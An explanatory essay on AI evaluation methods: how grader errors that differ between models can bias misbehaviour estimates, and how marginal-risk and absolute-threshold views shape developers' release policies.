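Correcting for grader error can make a comparison between models worse if the grader's error rates differ between them. Suppose an old and a new model both misbehave in 1.3% of runs, but the new model writes longer transcripts and the grader wrongly flags 4% of its clean ones, compared with 2% of the old model's. The grader then flags 5.0% of the new model's transcripts. An evaluator who corrects that figure using the old model's error rates will estimate that the new model misbehaves in 3.8% of runs and report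 that misbehaviour has tripled.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this can happen with real models. He summarises a grader's quality as J, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which is 0.78 in the example above. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 when marking Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when marking Qwen 2.5 7B. In one of his comparisons, using the same correction for both models produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. He tested grading of correct answers rather than misbehaviour, but the arithmetic is the same. Evaluators should measure the grader's errors separately for each model and report J, since a small J magnifies the effect of any mistake in the error rates.

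### Marginal risk and absolute thresholds

The choice of counterfactual becomes a policy question when a developer decides whether to release a model. On the marginal view, the decision depends on how much the model adds to the risk from what is already available. On the absolute view, a sufficiently dangerous capability requires strong safeguards regardless of what else is available.

The case for judging a model by its marginal risk is that withholding the model achieves little if a free alternative does the same thing, and denies people its benefits. UK AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the cyber ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer whose new model is no better than these could argue that its release would hardly help an attacker.

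The weakness is that "what is already available" changes with each release. In the example of the six releases, no developer adds more than 30%, yet the danger nearly quadruples. Several developers can also justify their releases by pointing to one another's. Models with equal ability can pose different risks, since a monitored service can refuse requests and close accounts, while nobody can recall an open model. A small margin is also hard to demonstrate. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues could take eight weeks of laboratory work and still not rule out a doubling.

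An absolute threshold does not drift in this way. With a limit of 5%, the fifth release in the example would trigger safeguards even though it is only 1.3 times as bad as the fourth. But someone has to choose the limit, and a result can reach it because of a flaw in the test, such as a leaked answer or a misconfigured network. The threshold may also trigger burdensome restrictions on a capability that is already widely available.

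Developers' policies contain elements of both the absolute and the marginal view. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets absolute capability thresholds at which a model requires stronger safeguards. But it also allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI's published evidence on Astra's cyber ability is also partly relative. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark whose answers might have leaked, so OpenAI built a newer set of 20 items, on which Astra did much better than Sol. Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework is closer to the marginal view. Its highest risk level is for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a capability that people can already get elsewhere would not qualify.

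A fixed counterfactual avoids some of the problems of both. In the same version of OpenAI's framework, the biology criterion is whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. This still measures what AI adds, but later releases can't raise the baseline. Hong and colleagues' control group, which had search but no AI, comes close to that baseline. Such a group will become harder to reproduce as AI spreads into ordinary websites, so evaluators who want to use this kind of baseline in future need to collect the human results now and keep the tasks unchanged.
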